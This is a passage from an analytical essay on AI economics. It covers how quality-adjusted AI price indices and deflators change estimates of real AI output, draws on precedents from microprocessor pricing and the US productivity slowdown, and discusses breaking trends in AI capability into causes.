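| Roodman | Since 2023 | Cheapest cost of running a benchmark | A benchmark score | 2.6 | 13-fold |

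Gundlach and colleagues found a 5- to 10-fold fall, a log rate of 1.6 to 2.3, which lies between the hedonic estimates and Epoch's 13-fold figure. The rows also cover different periods and products, so the differences between them do not measure how much each method matters.

### Why the cheapest model gets cheaper faster than the market

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens. An eleventh, just as capable, enters the market at $1, and the others keep their prices.

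| Method | Log fall | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 0 | 0% |
| Hedonic, all models equally weighted | 0.21 | 19% |
| Hedonic, with half of all tokens going to the new model | 1.15 | 68% |
| Cheapest model | 2.30 | 90% |

A study of the cheapest model excludes more expensive ones as soon as a better offer appears. An unweighted market index includes them until sellers withdraw them, even if they have no customers left. A weighted index lies somewhere in between, depending on how quickly customers switch.

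The lowest price also tends to fall as the number of models grows. In Zhu's data, a typical estimate is that 14 models exceeded a particular capability threshold in January 2025 and 268 did in July 2026. Even if every model's price came from the same distribution, the cheapest of 268 would probably cost less than the cheapest of 14. Customers who can choose freely benefit from this, but it does not mean that the typical model got cheaper.

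Errors in scores strengthen this effect. A cheap model may pass the threshold because of a lucky run or because its developer trained it for the test. One such model can set a new lowest price, but it would barely change an average across hundreds of models.

The measured rate of decline also depends on when measurement starts. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up. A study that tracks each level from when it first becomes available always includes this steep early fall, while an index of the whole market also includes many models whose abilities have been common for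 years.

In one of their examples of the early fall, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. At a constant rate, that would be roughly an 80-fold fall each year, six times Epoch's average rate.

Epoch's study also includes savings from using fewer tokens, because it allows any combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches the score. Cottier and colleagues measured price per token, so such savings cannot explain their even larger figures.

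The rate also depends on the choice of benchmark. Roodman and Bye report that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. Prices can also fall very unevenly on a single benchmark. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A yearly rate calculated just before that drop would have been very different from one calculated just after.

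But tracking the cheapest model does not always show a dramatic fall in price. Zhu did this with the same data as the hedonic index. The lowest token price fell by 0.46 a year in logs among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 0.84 among models above that month's 75th percentile. Both figures are within the range of Zhu's hedonic estimates and far below Epoch's 2.6.

So taking a minimum cannot by itself explain the 13-fold rate. Models could already reach Zhu's thresholds easily in January 2025, so Zhu's estimates miss much of the steep early fall in price. The thresholds also require a high score on a scale built from many benchmarks, which is harder to achieve by specialising in one test. Zhu's prices are also per token rather than per task. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributes. Zhu's data on cost per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that were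 ever the cheapest way to reach some level of performance in Epoch's data, which is too few to check the 13-fold figure.

Nils H. Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, objects that AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices may partly reflect subsidies from investors. Subsidies affect the rate of price decline only if they change. If sellers went from charging full cost to charging half, prices would halve with no improvement in the technology. Over a single year, that would account for a log fall of 0.69, more than Zhu's whole yearly rate but only about a quarter of Epoch's.

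A customer with a fixed task may see costs fall at close to the rate at which the price of the cheapest model that can do it falls. Someone who stays with the same model gains almost nothing. Most buyers on OpenRouter seem to have done something in between. The average price they paid per token fell by 17% a year, compared with 71% at constant quality, so they got most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

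## What does an error in the deflator do to measured growth?

To turn growth in spending into growth in output, statisticians remove the change in prices. In logs this is a subtraction:

real growth = nominal growth − price growth

If spending on AI doubles in a year, nominal growth is 0.69. If quality-adjusted prices fall by 0.51, subtracting −0.51 gives real growth of 1.20, which is a 3.3-fold rise in output. Other estimates of the price decline give very different results for the same spending:

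| Yearly fall in price | Real output after one year | After three such years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (Zhu, matched models) | 2.1-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.51 (Zhu, main hedonic index) | 3.3-fold | 37-fold |
| 0.89 (Zhu, best-guess scores) | 4.9-fold | 116-fold |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, cheapest way to reach a score) | 26-fold | about 17,600-fold |

An error in the deflator's growth rate causes an equally large error in measured real growth. If prices really fall by 0.51 log points a year and the official index shows a fall of only 0.07, measured growth is 0.44 log points too low every year. After five years, measured output is too low by a factor of nine.

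The effect on GDP depends on AI's share of the economy and on who buys it. If AI makes up 1% of final spending, an error of 0.44 changes GDP growth by about 0.44 percentage points. But much AI is sold to businesses, which use it to make other products. Suppose a developer sells $40 of AI to a software company, which sells $100 of software to households. GDP includes only the $100. If the deflator understates the developer's real output, it also understates the software company's real inputs, and so overstates the software company's contribution by the same amount. The error shifts measured growth from the developer's industry to the software company's, but doesn't change total GDP growth.

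### How microprocessor prices seemed to stop falling

Microprocessors, the main chips in computers, are the closest precedent. In the US producer price index, their prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) traced the apparent slowdown to a change in Intel's list prices.

In the early 2000s, Intel cut the price of old chips as better ones arrived. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year of launch, compared with only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. The producer price index tracks the prices of individual chips, so once most list prices stopped falling, it no longer captured most of the improvement in chips.

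The direction of this error was clear even without quality adjustment. The average list price of newly launched chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013 while the chips kept getting faster, so prices at constant quality must have fallen more quickly. The same check doesn't work for AI, because the average price of the models on sale rose slightly in Zhu's data.

Byrne and colleagues measured how much faster prices fell by running hedonic regressions with benchmark scores as the measure of quality. The scores came from SPEC, a non-profit that times chips on standard tasks such as word processing and speech recognition.

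| Average yearly fall in price | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer price index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, chip characteristics, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

If spending on microprocessors had been flat from 2009 to 2013, measured real output would have grown 6% a year under the official price index and 72% a year under the index that Byrne and colleagues prefer.

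They prefer prices from a chip's first year because later list prices are unreliable. If Intel gave hidden discounts on older chips, the list prices overstated what customers paid. If it did not, few customers would have bought old chips at those prices, and a regression that weights every price equally gives those prices too much influence. Zhu's AI index also gives old listings the same weight as new ones, so it may understate the fall in price for the same reason.

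The last row of the table, which uses technical characteristics such as clock speed and the number of cores instead of SPEC scores, shows a slowdown much like the official one. *Measuring Moore's Law*, which uses detailed chip characteristics, also finds a slowdown in price declines for Intel's processors. The estimates disagree because they measure quality differently. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips overheated, but Intel kept improving performance by other means. Byrne and colleagues argue that anyone who trusts the characteristics must believe one of two implausible things: that chips hardly improved after 2004, or that buyers placed very little value on performance.

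This is a good argument for using benchmarks to measure quality, but SPEC had an advantage over AI benchmarks. Its scores come from the time a chip takes to finish a task, so a chip that scores twice as high does the same work in half the time, whereas doubling an AI capability score has no such meaning.

The correction also barely changed GDP. Most microprocessors are inputs to other products, and only exports net of imports count directly.

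### How US agencies treat AI services now

No official price index covers AI services separately, according to *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026). When a business pays for an AI model by the token, the national accounts record the purchase as an intermediate input.

For consumer software, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without quality adjustment, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the resulting index as its deflator. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), explains why this once worked reasonably well. Sellers discounted old versions when new ones came out, so a matched-model index picked up the improvement indirectly. Subscription software that is updated continuously has no old version to discount, so the index can't pick up its improvement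 this way.

BLS does adjust some other products for quality. It uses hedonic regression for smartphones, and for personal computers it prices changes in components such as the processor and memory. These adjustments do not always make measured prices fall faster. For televisions, BLS found small effects in both directions. One comparison found that a matched-model index for televisions would have fallen about 1.4% a year faster than the published one.

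The lack of adjustment for software became noticeable when the software price index jumped. After falling about 5% a year for decades, the index rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. Barbarino and colleagues calculated that software accounted for more than half of the increase in the core goods price index over those four months. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports that by June the software index was a record 17% above its level a year earlier.

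Some of that rise came from flash drives, whose prices rose about 70% as data centres bought up memory chips. The consumer price category includes flash drives, but the spending category that the index deflates does not. Part of the rest may be a change in quantity. If subscribers pay a flat fee for a product and use its AI features more, the seller may raise the fee to cover the extra computing costs. The index records a price increase, although the subscribers are also getting more.

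Barbarino and colleagues then tried a quality adjustment based on AI benchmarks. They made 117 comparisons between successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the four months. Not all of this improvement would reach users of a spreadsheet or word processor, so they assumed either a quarter or a half of it did.

| Adjustment | Annual rate of increase |
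|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Flash drives and blank discs removed | 52% |
| Also adjusted for a quarter of the benchmark gain | 22% |
| Also adjusted for half of the benchmark gain | 1% |

The result depends almost entirely on an assumed share that nobody has measured. The 39.4% is also an average of percentage gains in scores, and these gains can differ widely between tests of the same two models. The exercise shows that benchmark gains could have a large effect on measured software inflation, but it does not establish the actual size of that effect.

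In Brookings' *Counting AI*, the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose that statistical agencies develop experimental software price indices that adjust for quality using benchmark scores, reliability measures, user ratings and usage data. They are concerned that developers often add AI to existing products without changing the price. If better tools make a model twice as useful while its recorded cost stays flat, generic software deflators do not capture the gain.

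They also propose an index of AI use based on the number of tokens that companies process. This would need no deflator, but it would count a token from a weak model the same as one from a strong model. If a new model did the same work with a tenth of the tokens, the index would show AI use falling.

Zhu thinks benchmark-based adjustment is feasible with public data, but argues that an agency should publish the range of results under different treatments of measurement error and test the distances on its capability scale as well as the rankings. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics have already tried something similar for cloud computing, using exploratory hedonic models that measured quality by either the provider's own performance benchmark or the processors' characteristics.

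Even the spending data for this calculation are incomplete. Federal surveys mostly record whether firms use AI, not what they pay for it. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the 2025 wave of a large annual business survey is due to include questions about AI expenses. As of mid-2026, the latest available data from that survey were for 2023.

### Estimates of real AI output

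Without official figures, researchers have built their own. Of these, the estimate of more than 2,000% growth a year, mentioned at the start, has the widest gap between nominal and real growth. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) explain how they calculated it in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper from June. Their Peterson Institute publications report the same calculation, so those publications do not independently support the estimate.

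Korinek and McKelvey estimate how many hours the chips in US data centres ran from the mix of chips installed, the power each chip draws, and projections of the power the data centres consumed. They multiply the hours by rental prices to get spending on AI computation, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity grew faster than spending, about threefold a year, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

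They then assume that half of the computation trains models and half runs them for users, and adjust each half separately. For running models, they track the lowest token price on OpenRouter within each tier of performance, which fell 35-fold a year. Answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, so they reduce the fall to about 16-fold. For training, they use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year.

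In 2025, the real output of running models therefore grew about 39-fold (2.4 times the spending, multiplied by 16), and the real output of training grew about ninefold. The overall growth of 2,271% is the plain average of the two growth rates. The Fisher index is the Bureau of Economic Analysis' standard formula, and Korinek and McKelvey use it elsewhere in the paper. When the two halves have equal shares of spending, it reduces to a geometric mean, which would give about 18.5-fold growth, or 1,750%.

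The choice of deflator matters far more. Bontadini and colleagues built a rival one from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The posted price of leading models fell 24.5% a year, and the price divided by the model's ECI score fell 38.5% a year. Applied to the same spending, the different deflators give these results for running models in 2025:

| Deflator | Yearly fall in price | Growth in real output |
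|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.4-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 38.5% | 3.9-fold |
| Zhu, main hedonic index | 40% | 4.0-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues, weighted by tokens | 71% | 8.4-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |

The close agreement between the two figures near 40% is partly luck. Dividing a price by an ECI score is not a valid adjustment, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and moving it would change the result.

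Korinek and McKelvey's deflator avoids that problem by holding the performance tier fixed. However, it tracks only the price of the cheapest model in each tier, while their spending figure covers every model. Suppose a new open model enters a tier at a sixteenth of the previous lowest price, and most customers stay with the model they already use. Those customers get the same service for the same money, yet the calculation multiplies their measured output by 16. The price data come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), who found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence and that such price differences persist. The gap would inflate measured growth only if it widened.

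The method also combines a deflator based on selling prices with spending based on the cost of computation. This works only if sellers' markups stay the same. If markups shrank, part of the fall in prices came from lower profits, and the estimate of output growth is too high. One advantage of measuring spending by the cost of computation is that it includes free services, which bring in little or no revenue but still use electricity and chips.

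### Does a higher score mean more value?

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate country that imports electricity and labour and sells AI services. In 2025 it was $251 billion in current dollars but $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the size of the whole US economy. The larger figure is what 2025's output would have cost at 2023 prices. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so it does not measure what users gained.

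Growth in real output can differ widely from the value buyers gain, as a simple case shows. A firm spends $100 on AI in each of two years, while the price of one unit falls from $100 to $6.25. It buys one unit in the first year and 16 in the second, so real output rises 16-fold. The firm's gain is at least $93.75, the saving on the unit it would have bought anyway. It is at most $1,500, the value of all 16 units at the old price minus the $100 spent. The gain within that range depends on how quickly the value of each extra unit falls. If the firm would spend $100 on AI at any price, the second unit is worth about $50 to it and the sixteenth about $6, and the total gain is about $277.

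That pattern of demand has an elasticity of one, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by 1%. This is plausible for AI models, since Demirer and colleagues estimate short-run elasticities just above one in that market. But the estimates are preliminary, and the elasticity may be higher in the long run as businesses find more uses for cheap AI.

Hedonic indices have a related limit. Zhu cites the economist Ariel Pakes (2003), who showed that a hedonic index gives only an upper bound on the change in the cost of living. If a customer paid $10 for a capability last year and can buy it for $6 this year, they are at least $4 better off, because they could buy the same thing and keep the difference. They may gain more by choosing something else, but the index does not measure that extra gain.

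Even the $4 figure holds only if someone sells that capability for $6. Model A from the first section still costs $10 after the better model B arrives at the same price. The regression now puts the price of A's capability at $5, but no seller offers it for that, so a customer whose work A already did perfectly has saved nothing. The index describes the price schedule correctly but overstates this customer's saving. A deflator based on the cheapest model at a fixed score does better here because customers can actually buy the cheaper model, provided that it does their own work as well as it does the benchmark.

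Byrne and colleagues found that faster chips sold for more in every period they studied, and Zhu found the same for more capable AI models. These findings give some support to benchmark-based adjustment, since buyers would not pay extra for performance that was worthless to them. But a market price reflects the buyers who choose the better product, and Demirer and colleagues found that demand for intelligence varies widely between applications. The premium AI sellers charged for capability also fell by about half over Zhu's period, so later gains in score counted for less in the index.

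Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They present their figures as a measure of what the AI sector could produce, and say that conventional GDP still tracks human welfare accurately. As an upper bound, they estimate that US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final goods. They also argue that AI output would be growing extraordinarily fast even if they had overstated the quality gains somewhat. The fourfold growth implied by Zhu's index would also be extraordinarily fast, though it is about a tenth of Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for running models.

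Their stronger argument is about the future. Better chips and free internet services made people more productive, so the benefits were limited by how much people could do with them. AI may replace some of that human work, in which case the extra output would not depend on someone using it. The sixteenth unit of AI might then be worth nearly as much to the firm in the example as the first, because each unit does a job the firm would otherwise have paid a person to do.

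## How have economists split a measured slowdown into causes?

A faulty deflator can make growth look slower than it is, so when official growth falls, economists have to work out how much of the fall is real. They have done this in most detail for the US productivity slowdown that began around 2004. Their main tool is growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among the inputs that produced it and leaves a remainder:

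output growth = s_K × capital growth + s_L × labour growth + residual

Here s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers, which add up to one. Economists call the residual total factor productivity (TFP) growth. To split a slowdown, they calculate each term for two periods and take the differences. Suppose capital earns 30% of income, capital growth drops from 5% to 4% a year, and labour growth drops from 1% to zero:

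| Contribution to yearly growth | First period | Second period | Part of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Labour | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 |
| Residual | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Output | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Nearly half of this slowdown comes from labour. Why labour stopped growing, and what lies behind the residual, are separate questions.

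### Vollrath's account of slower US growth

In *Fully Grown*, a lecture on his 2020 book of the same name, Vollrath (2021) attributes the slowdown to specific causes. US GDP per person grew 2.25% a year from 1950 to 2000, but 1.00% a year from 2000 to 2016.

| Cause | Percentage points a year | Share of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller families and ageing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Shift from goods to services | 0.20 | 16% |
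| Less movement of workers between firms, and less turnover of firms | 0.15 | 12% |
| Less geographic mobility | 0.10 | 8% |
| Taxes and regulation, trade, inequality | 0 | 0% |

The baby boomers raised the share of Americans in work when they grew up and lowered it when they retired. The shift to services lowers average productivity growth even if no industry slows down. If productivity grows 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, moving ten percentage points of spending from goods to services lowers average growth by 0.2 points. Vollrath explains in an article for the LSE that services lag because customers notice when less labour goes into them. Diners would complain if a restaurant had half its staff missing, while nobody would notice if a laptop had taken half as much labour to make.

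The causes add up to exactly 1.25 points, which is less reassuring than it looks. Vollrath's growth accounts for the same periods divide the slowdown differently:

| Contribution to yearly growth | 1950–2000 | 2000–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | −0.22 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Human capital | 0.96 | −0.15 | −1.11 |
| – workers per person | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| – education | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
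| – experience and hours | −0.20 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Productivity | 1.51 | 1.26 | −0.25 |
| GDP per person | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

(Some columns are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

The 0.80 points attributed to families and ageing match the fall in workers per person, which would leave slower growth in schooling out of the list of causes. In *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, a review of the book, Clancy instead takes the 0.80 to cover all of human capital, but that fell by 1.11. The list also attributes 0.45 points to services, turnover and mobility, which all act through productivity, but productivity growth fell by only 0.25. Either something else raised productivity growth by 0.20 points or the estimates for these three causes are too large.

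The share of the slowdown attributed to productivity also depends on the end date. It was 39% (0.41 of 1.04 points) up to 2008 and 20% up to 2016.

Clancy concludes that technological progress may not have slowed at all, since other causes can explain the whole fall. That conclusion depends on whether those causes are themselves results of slower technological progress. Fewer new firms may reflect weaker competition or a smaller workforce, but Clancy accepts that they may also reflect a shortage of innovations to build a firm on.

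### Did the statistics create the slowdown?

US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Uncounted benefits from smartphones, search engines and social networks could explain the whole fall only if official figures understated annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points more after 2004 than before.

Worsening measurement does not seem to explain the US productivity slowdown. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) re-estimated business-sector growth in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, using better price indices for computers, communications equipment, software and specialised electronics. They also counted more of firms' spending on areas such as training and reorganisation as investment.

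| Yearly growth in output per hour | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 points |
| Corrections | +0.49 | +0.18 | +0.31 |
| Corrected | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 points |

Rougher corrections for internet access, online shopping, globalisation and fracking reduce the slowdown by about 0.2 points, but it remains slightly larger than in the official figures.

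The price index for computers became less accurate, understating the yearly fall in prices by about 8 percentage points before 2004 and 12 afterwards. But American production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so the larger error distorted measured output less. Byrne and colleagues also assumed, only for the years after 2004, that software prices fell 5% a year faster than reported. Even that added just 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth.

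Corrections of this kind change TFP even less, because better equipment is an input as well as an output. Suppose computers make up 4% of output and earn 6% of income, and statisticians miss 5 points of their yearly improvement. True output then grows 0.2 points faster than measured. But in the long run capital also grows faster than measured, which contributes 0.3 points to output growth, so true TFP growth is 0.1 points lower than measured. In the actual data, the corrections to investment goods raised the TFP slowdown only from 1.33 to 1.37 points.

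Another problem with the mismeasurement explanation is that official statistics would have to be missing a large amount of output. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that US GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher without the slowdown, or $8,400 per person. The published version, Syverson (2017), put the figure at $3 trillion or more.

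Syverson compared the $2.7 trillion gap with estimates of consumer surplus, the value users get from the internet beyond what they pay for it. Most studies implied less than $150 billion a year. The largest estimate, $842 billion, came from valuing nearly eleven hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage, and was less than a third of the gap.

The industries that make digital products would also have had to grow extraordinarily fast. Their real output grew about 1.6-fold between 2004 and 2015, and adding the missing $2.7 trillion would make that 4.8-fold. For that to be right, their prices would have had to fall 9.3% a year instead of the official 1.4%. An error that large is plausible for a single product, and the official index for microprocessors was further off. But the error would have to average that much across Syverson's whole group, which also includes telephone companies,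 broadcasters and film studios.

If poor measurement of digital technology caused the slowdown, places that use more of it should have slowed more. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 countries Syverson examined, all except Spain, and the size of the fall had no statistically significant relationship with the share of households that had broadband. But this estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error allows a country with 70% of households on broadband to have slowed by up to about 0.7 percentage points more than one with 30%, and the average slowdown was only 1.2 points. The share of the economy devoted to producing digital technology had no statistically significant effect either.

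The evidence from industries is more persuasive. Byrne and colleagues found a pronounced slowdown in retail, wholesale and other industries whose output is relatively easy to measure. They also found that the economy's shift towards badly measured services mattered little. Fixing each industry's weight at its 1987 level changed TFP growth by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point in any period. This is consistent with Vollrath's estimate of 0.20 points for services, because he compares the years since 2000 with the whole half-century before.

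Syverson also looked at national income, which should equal GDP but is calculated from different data. Income has exceeded measured output since 2004, as it would if firms paid workers to make products and then gave those products away. But the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and the extra income went to profits instead of wages.

### Growth missed when new products replace old ones

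All these corrections concern particular products, mostly digital ones. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) found a large bias across the whole economy. When a rival's better product drives an old one off the market, statisticians often no longer have a price for the old product, so they fill the gap with the average price change of the surviving products, which have usually improved less.

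Aghion and colleagues give an example in their 2018 working paper. Prices rise 4% for the 80% of products that do not change. Existing makers improve another 10% of products, and rivals' products replace the last 10%. Quality-adjusted prices fall 6% in both groups. True inflation is 2%. Leaving out the replaced products gives 2.9%, so measured real growth is 0.9 points too low.

To estimate the bias, they tracked how much of the market existing business sites lost to new ones:

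missing growth = ln(S_before / S_after) / (σ − 1)

S is the market share of the sites that operate in both years, and σ measures how readily customers switch between sellers. If the share falls by 2% and σ is 5, missing growth is about 0.5 percentage points. When customers switch more readily, a smaller improvement is enough to explain the same loss of customers. Market shares were measured by employment, and new sites were counted only once they were five years old.

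| Yearly growth | 1983–1995 | 1996–2005 | 2006–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity | 1.80% | 2.68% | 0.98% |
| Missing growth | 0.52 points | 0.48 points | 0.65 points |
| Corrected productivity | 2.32% | 3.16% | 1.63% |

Official statistics therefore missed about half a percentage point of growth a year throughout the period. The missing amount rose by only 0.17 points after 2005, while measured growth fell by 1.70 points, so the increase explains a tenth of the slowdown. Missing growth rose from 15% to 40% of true growth, but mainly because true growth had fallen.

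The estimate of a tenth varies with the method, though no variant comes close to explaining the whole slowdown. Measured with payroll instead of employment, missing growth rose by 0.42 points, a quarter of the slowdown. When new sites were counted from their first year, it fell by 0.13 points. Most of the missing growth came from shops, restaurants and hotels, where a new competitor usually needs a new building. A software company can launch a product without opening an office, so the method probably misses growth in the industries the original argument was about.

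### Why the contributions are not unique

Suppose productivity grows 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, and each is half of the economy. Average growth is 2%. Later, services make up three-quarters of the economy and productivity growth in goods has dropped to 2%, so the average is 1.25%. How much of the fall of 0.75 points comes from the shift to services depends on which change is calculated first:

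| Order of calculation | Shift to services | Slower growth in goods |
|---|---|---|
| Shift first | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slower growth first | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both calculations are correct. The shift reduces growth more when goods are still far ahead of services, so part of the fall comes from the two changes together. Averaging the results from the two orders attributes 0.375 points to each change, but this way of dividing the joint part is a convention and doesn't show what caused it.

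Published estimates vary for similar reasons. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) calculated that US productivity would have grown 0.2 to 0.3 points a year faster from 1947 to 2010 without the shift to services, depending on the counterfactual. Byrne and colleagues widened their definition of investment, which raised the growth of both output and capital. It also raised capital's share of income, which increased the weight on all capital growth. This interaction changed the correction to TFP growth in 1995–2004 from +0.09 points to −0.08.

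One cause can also act through another. In *The Slowdown We Wanted*, Clancy notes that a slower-growing workforce leaves fewer people for new firms to hire. If that is why fewer firms start up, the effect of human capital in Vollrath's list rises from 0.80 points to about 0.95. In *From Population Growth to TFP Growth*, Inokuma and Sánchez (2025) model a related effect, in which slower population growth leaves the economy with a larger share of old firms. They estimate that this lowered US TFP growth by 0.3 points from 1970 onwards. Growth accounting would include that effect in the residual, where it is easy to mistake for a shortage of new technology.

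Economists usually explain the residual, the part of a slowdown that measured factors don't account for, by ruling out alternatives. After ruling out mismeasurement, Byrne and colleagues suggested that the internet and the reorganisation of retail supply chains had given productivity a one-time boost that ended by the mid-2000s. This explanation is plausible, but it rests more on the timing and the failure of the alternatives than on direct measurement of the boost.

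The choice of baseline changes what needs explaining. Syverson puts labour productivity growth at 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1994. Growth after 2004 was only 0.3 percentage points slower than that, but 1.5 points slower than growth from 1995 to 2004. If the earlier period is the baseline, the puzzle is why growth was so fast from 1995 to 2004.

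## Can a change in the pace of AI progress be split into causes?

An analyst can build a growth account for AI much as economists do for output. On a capability scale such as the ECI, a year's measured gain is

measured gain = training computation + better algorithms + spending per task + changes in the test set + exposure to the test + saturation + residual

Each term is the number of points one cause added or removed during the year. The residual makes the equation hold for any values of the other terms, so the breakdown is only as informative as the separate measurements of those terms.

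| Term | What it contains | Progress or measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Larger training runs | Progress |
| Better algorithms | Better model designs, data and training methods | Progress |
| Spending per task | Longer reasoning, more tool use, more attempts | Depends on the question |
| Changes in the test set | New tasks that suit newer models better or worse than the old tasks did | Measurement |
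| Exposure to the test | Memorised answers and practice on similar material | Measurement, except for practice that carries over to other work |
| Saturation | Gains that a test near its ceiling misses | Measurement |
| Residual | Other causes, plus the errors in every other term | Unknown |

The first two terms make up the underlying rate, which is how fast models would improve on an unchanged, unseen test with a fixed budget per task.

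### A slowdown with no change underneath

Suppose a capability scale shows a gain of 2.0 units in one year and 1.4 in the next.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying rate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Spending per task | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Exposure to the test | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| New tasks | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Saturation | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Measured gain | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

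Measured progress slowed by 0.6 units, but the underlying rate did not change. Exposure inflated the measured gain in both years, but by less in the second, which contributed to the slowdown.

If spending per task counts as progress, then progress fell from 1.7 to 1.5, and a third of the measured slowdown was real. None of the slowdown was real if progress means only improvement in the models themselves.

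In practice an analyst knows only some of these numbers. Suppose the underlying rate consists of 0.6 from computation and 0.6 from algorithms in both years. If an analyst can measure computation and spending per task and attributes the rest to algorithms, the estimate for algorithms is 0.9 in the first year and 0.5 in the second, so algorithmic progress seems to have nearly halved even though it was constant.

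### The speed-up of 2024

The best-documented change of pace is an acceleration. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records up to the end of 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the break between the lines. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
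|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them with BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. BIC favoured the broken line by odds of about 5.7 to 1, and the broken line scored better in about 80% of randomly resampled datasets. This is decent evidence, but probably weaker than the odds suggest, because BIC counts the date of the break as one parameter even though the search could pick the best-fitting of thousands of dates.

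Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI checked for this in its later comparison of four measures by interpolating between record-setting models, and still found an acceleration in three of the measures.

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on METR's revised estimates, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months since 2024, down from seven months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Some of the speedup came from METR revising its tasks.

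The date of the break fits poorly with the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a similar two-line fit to METR's data, repeated thousands of times with a fifth of the models left out. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between February and May. But Epoch's fit to METR's horizons put the break in October 2024, with an acceleration of only 40%.

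Part of the puzzle may come from requiring the two lines to meet. In Epoch's later comparison, reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a steeper slope. Suppose capability rises 6 points a year, jumps by 4 points in September 2024, and then rises 14 points a year. The second line, extended backwards, crosses the first in March 2024. A fit that allows no jump therefore tends to put the break about six months too early.

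Another possibility is that developers were already using reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check before models produced long written reasoning. Readers of the post on METR's trend point to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software in June 2024 although it was not a reasoning model.

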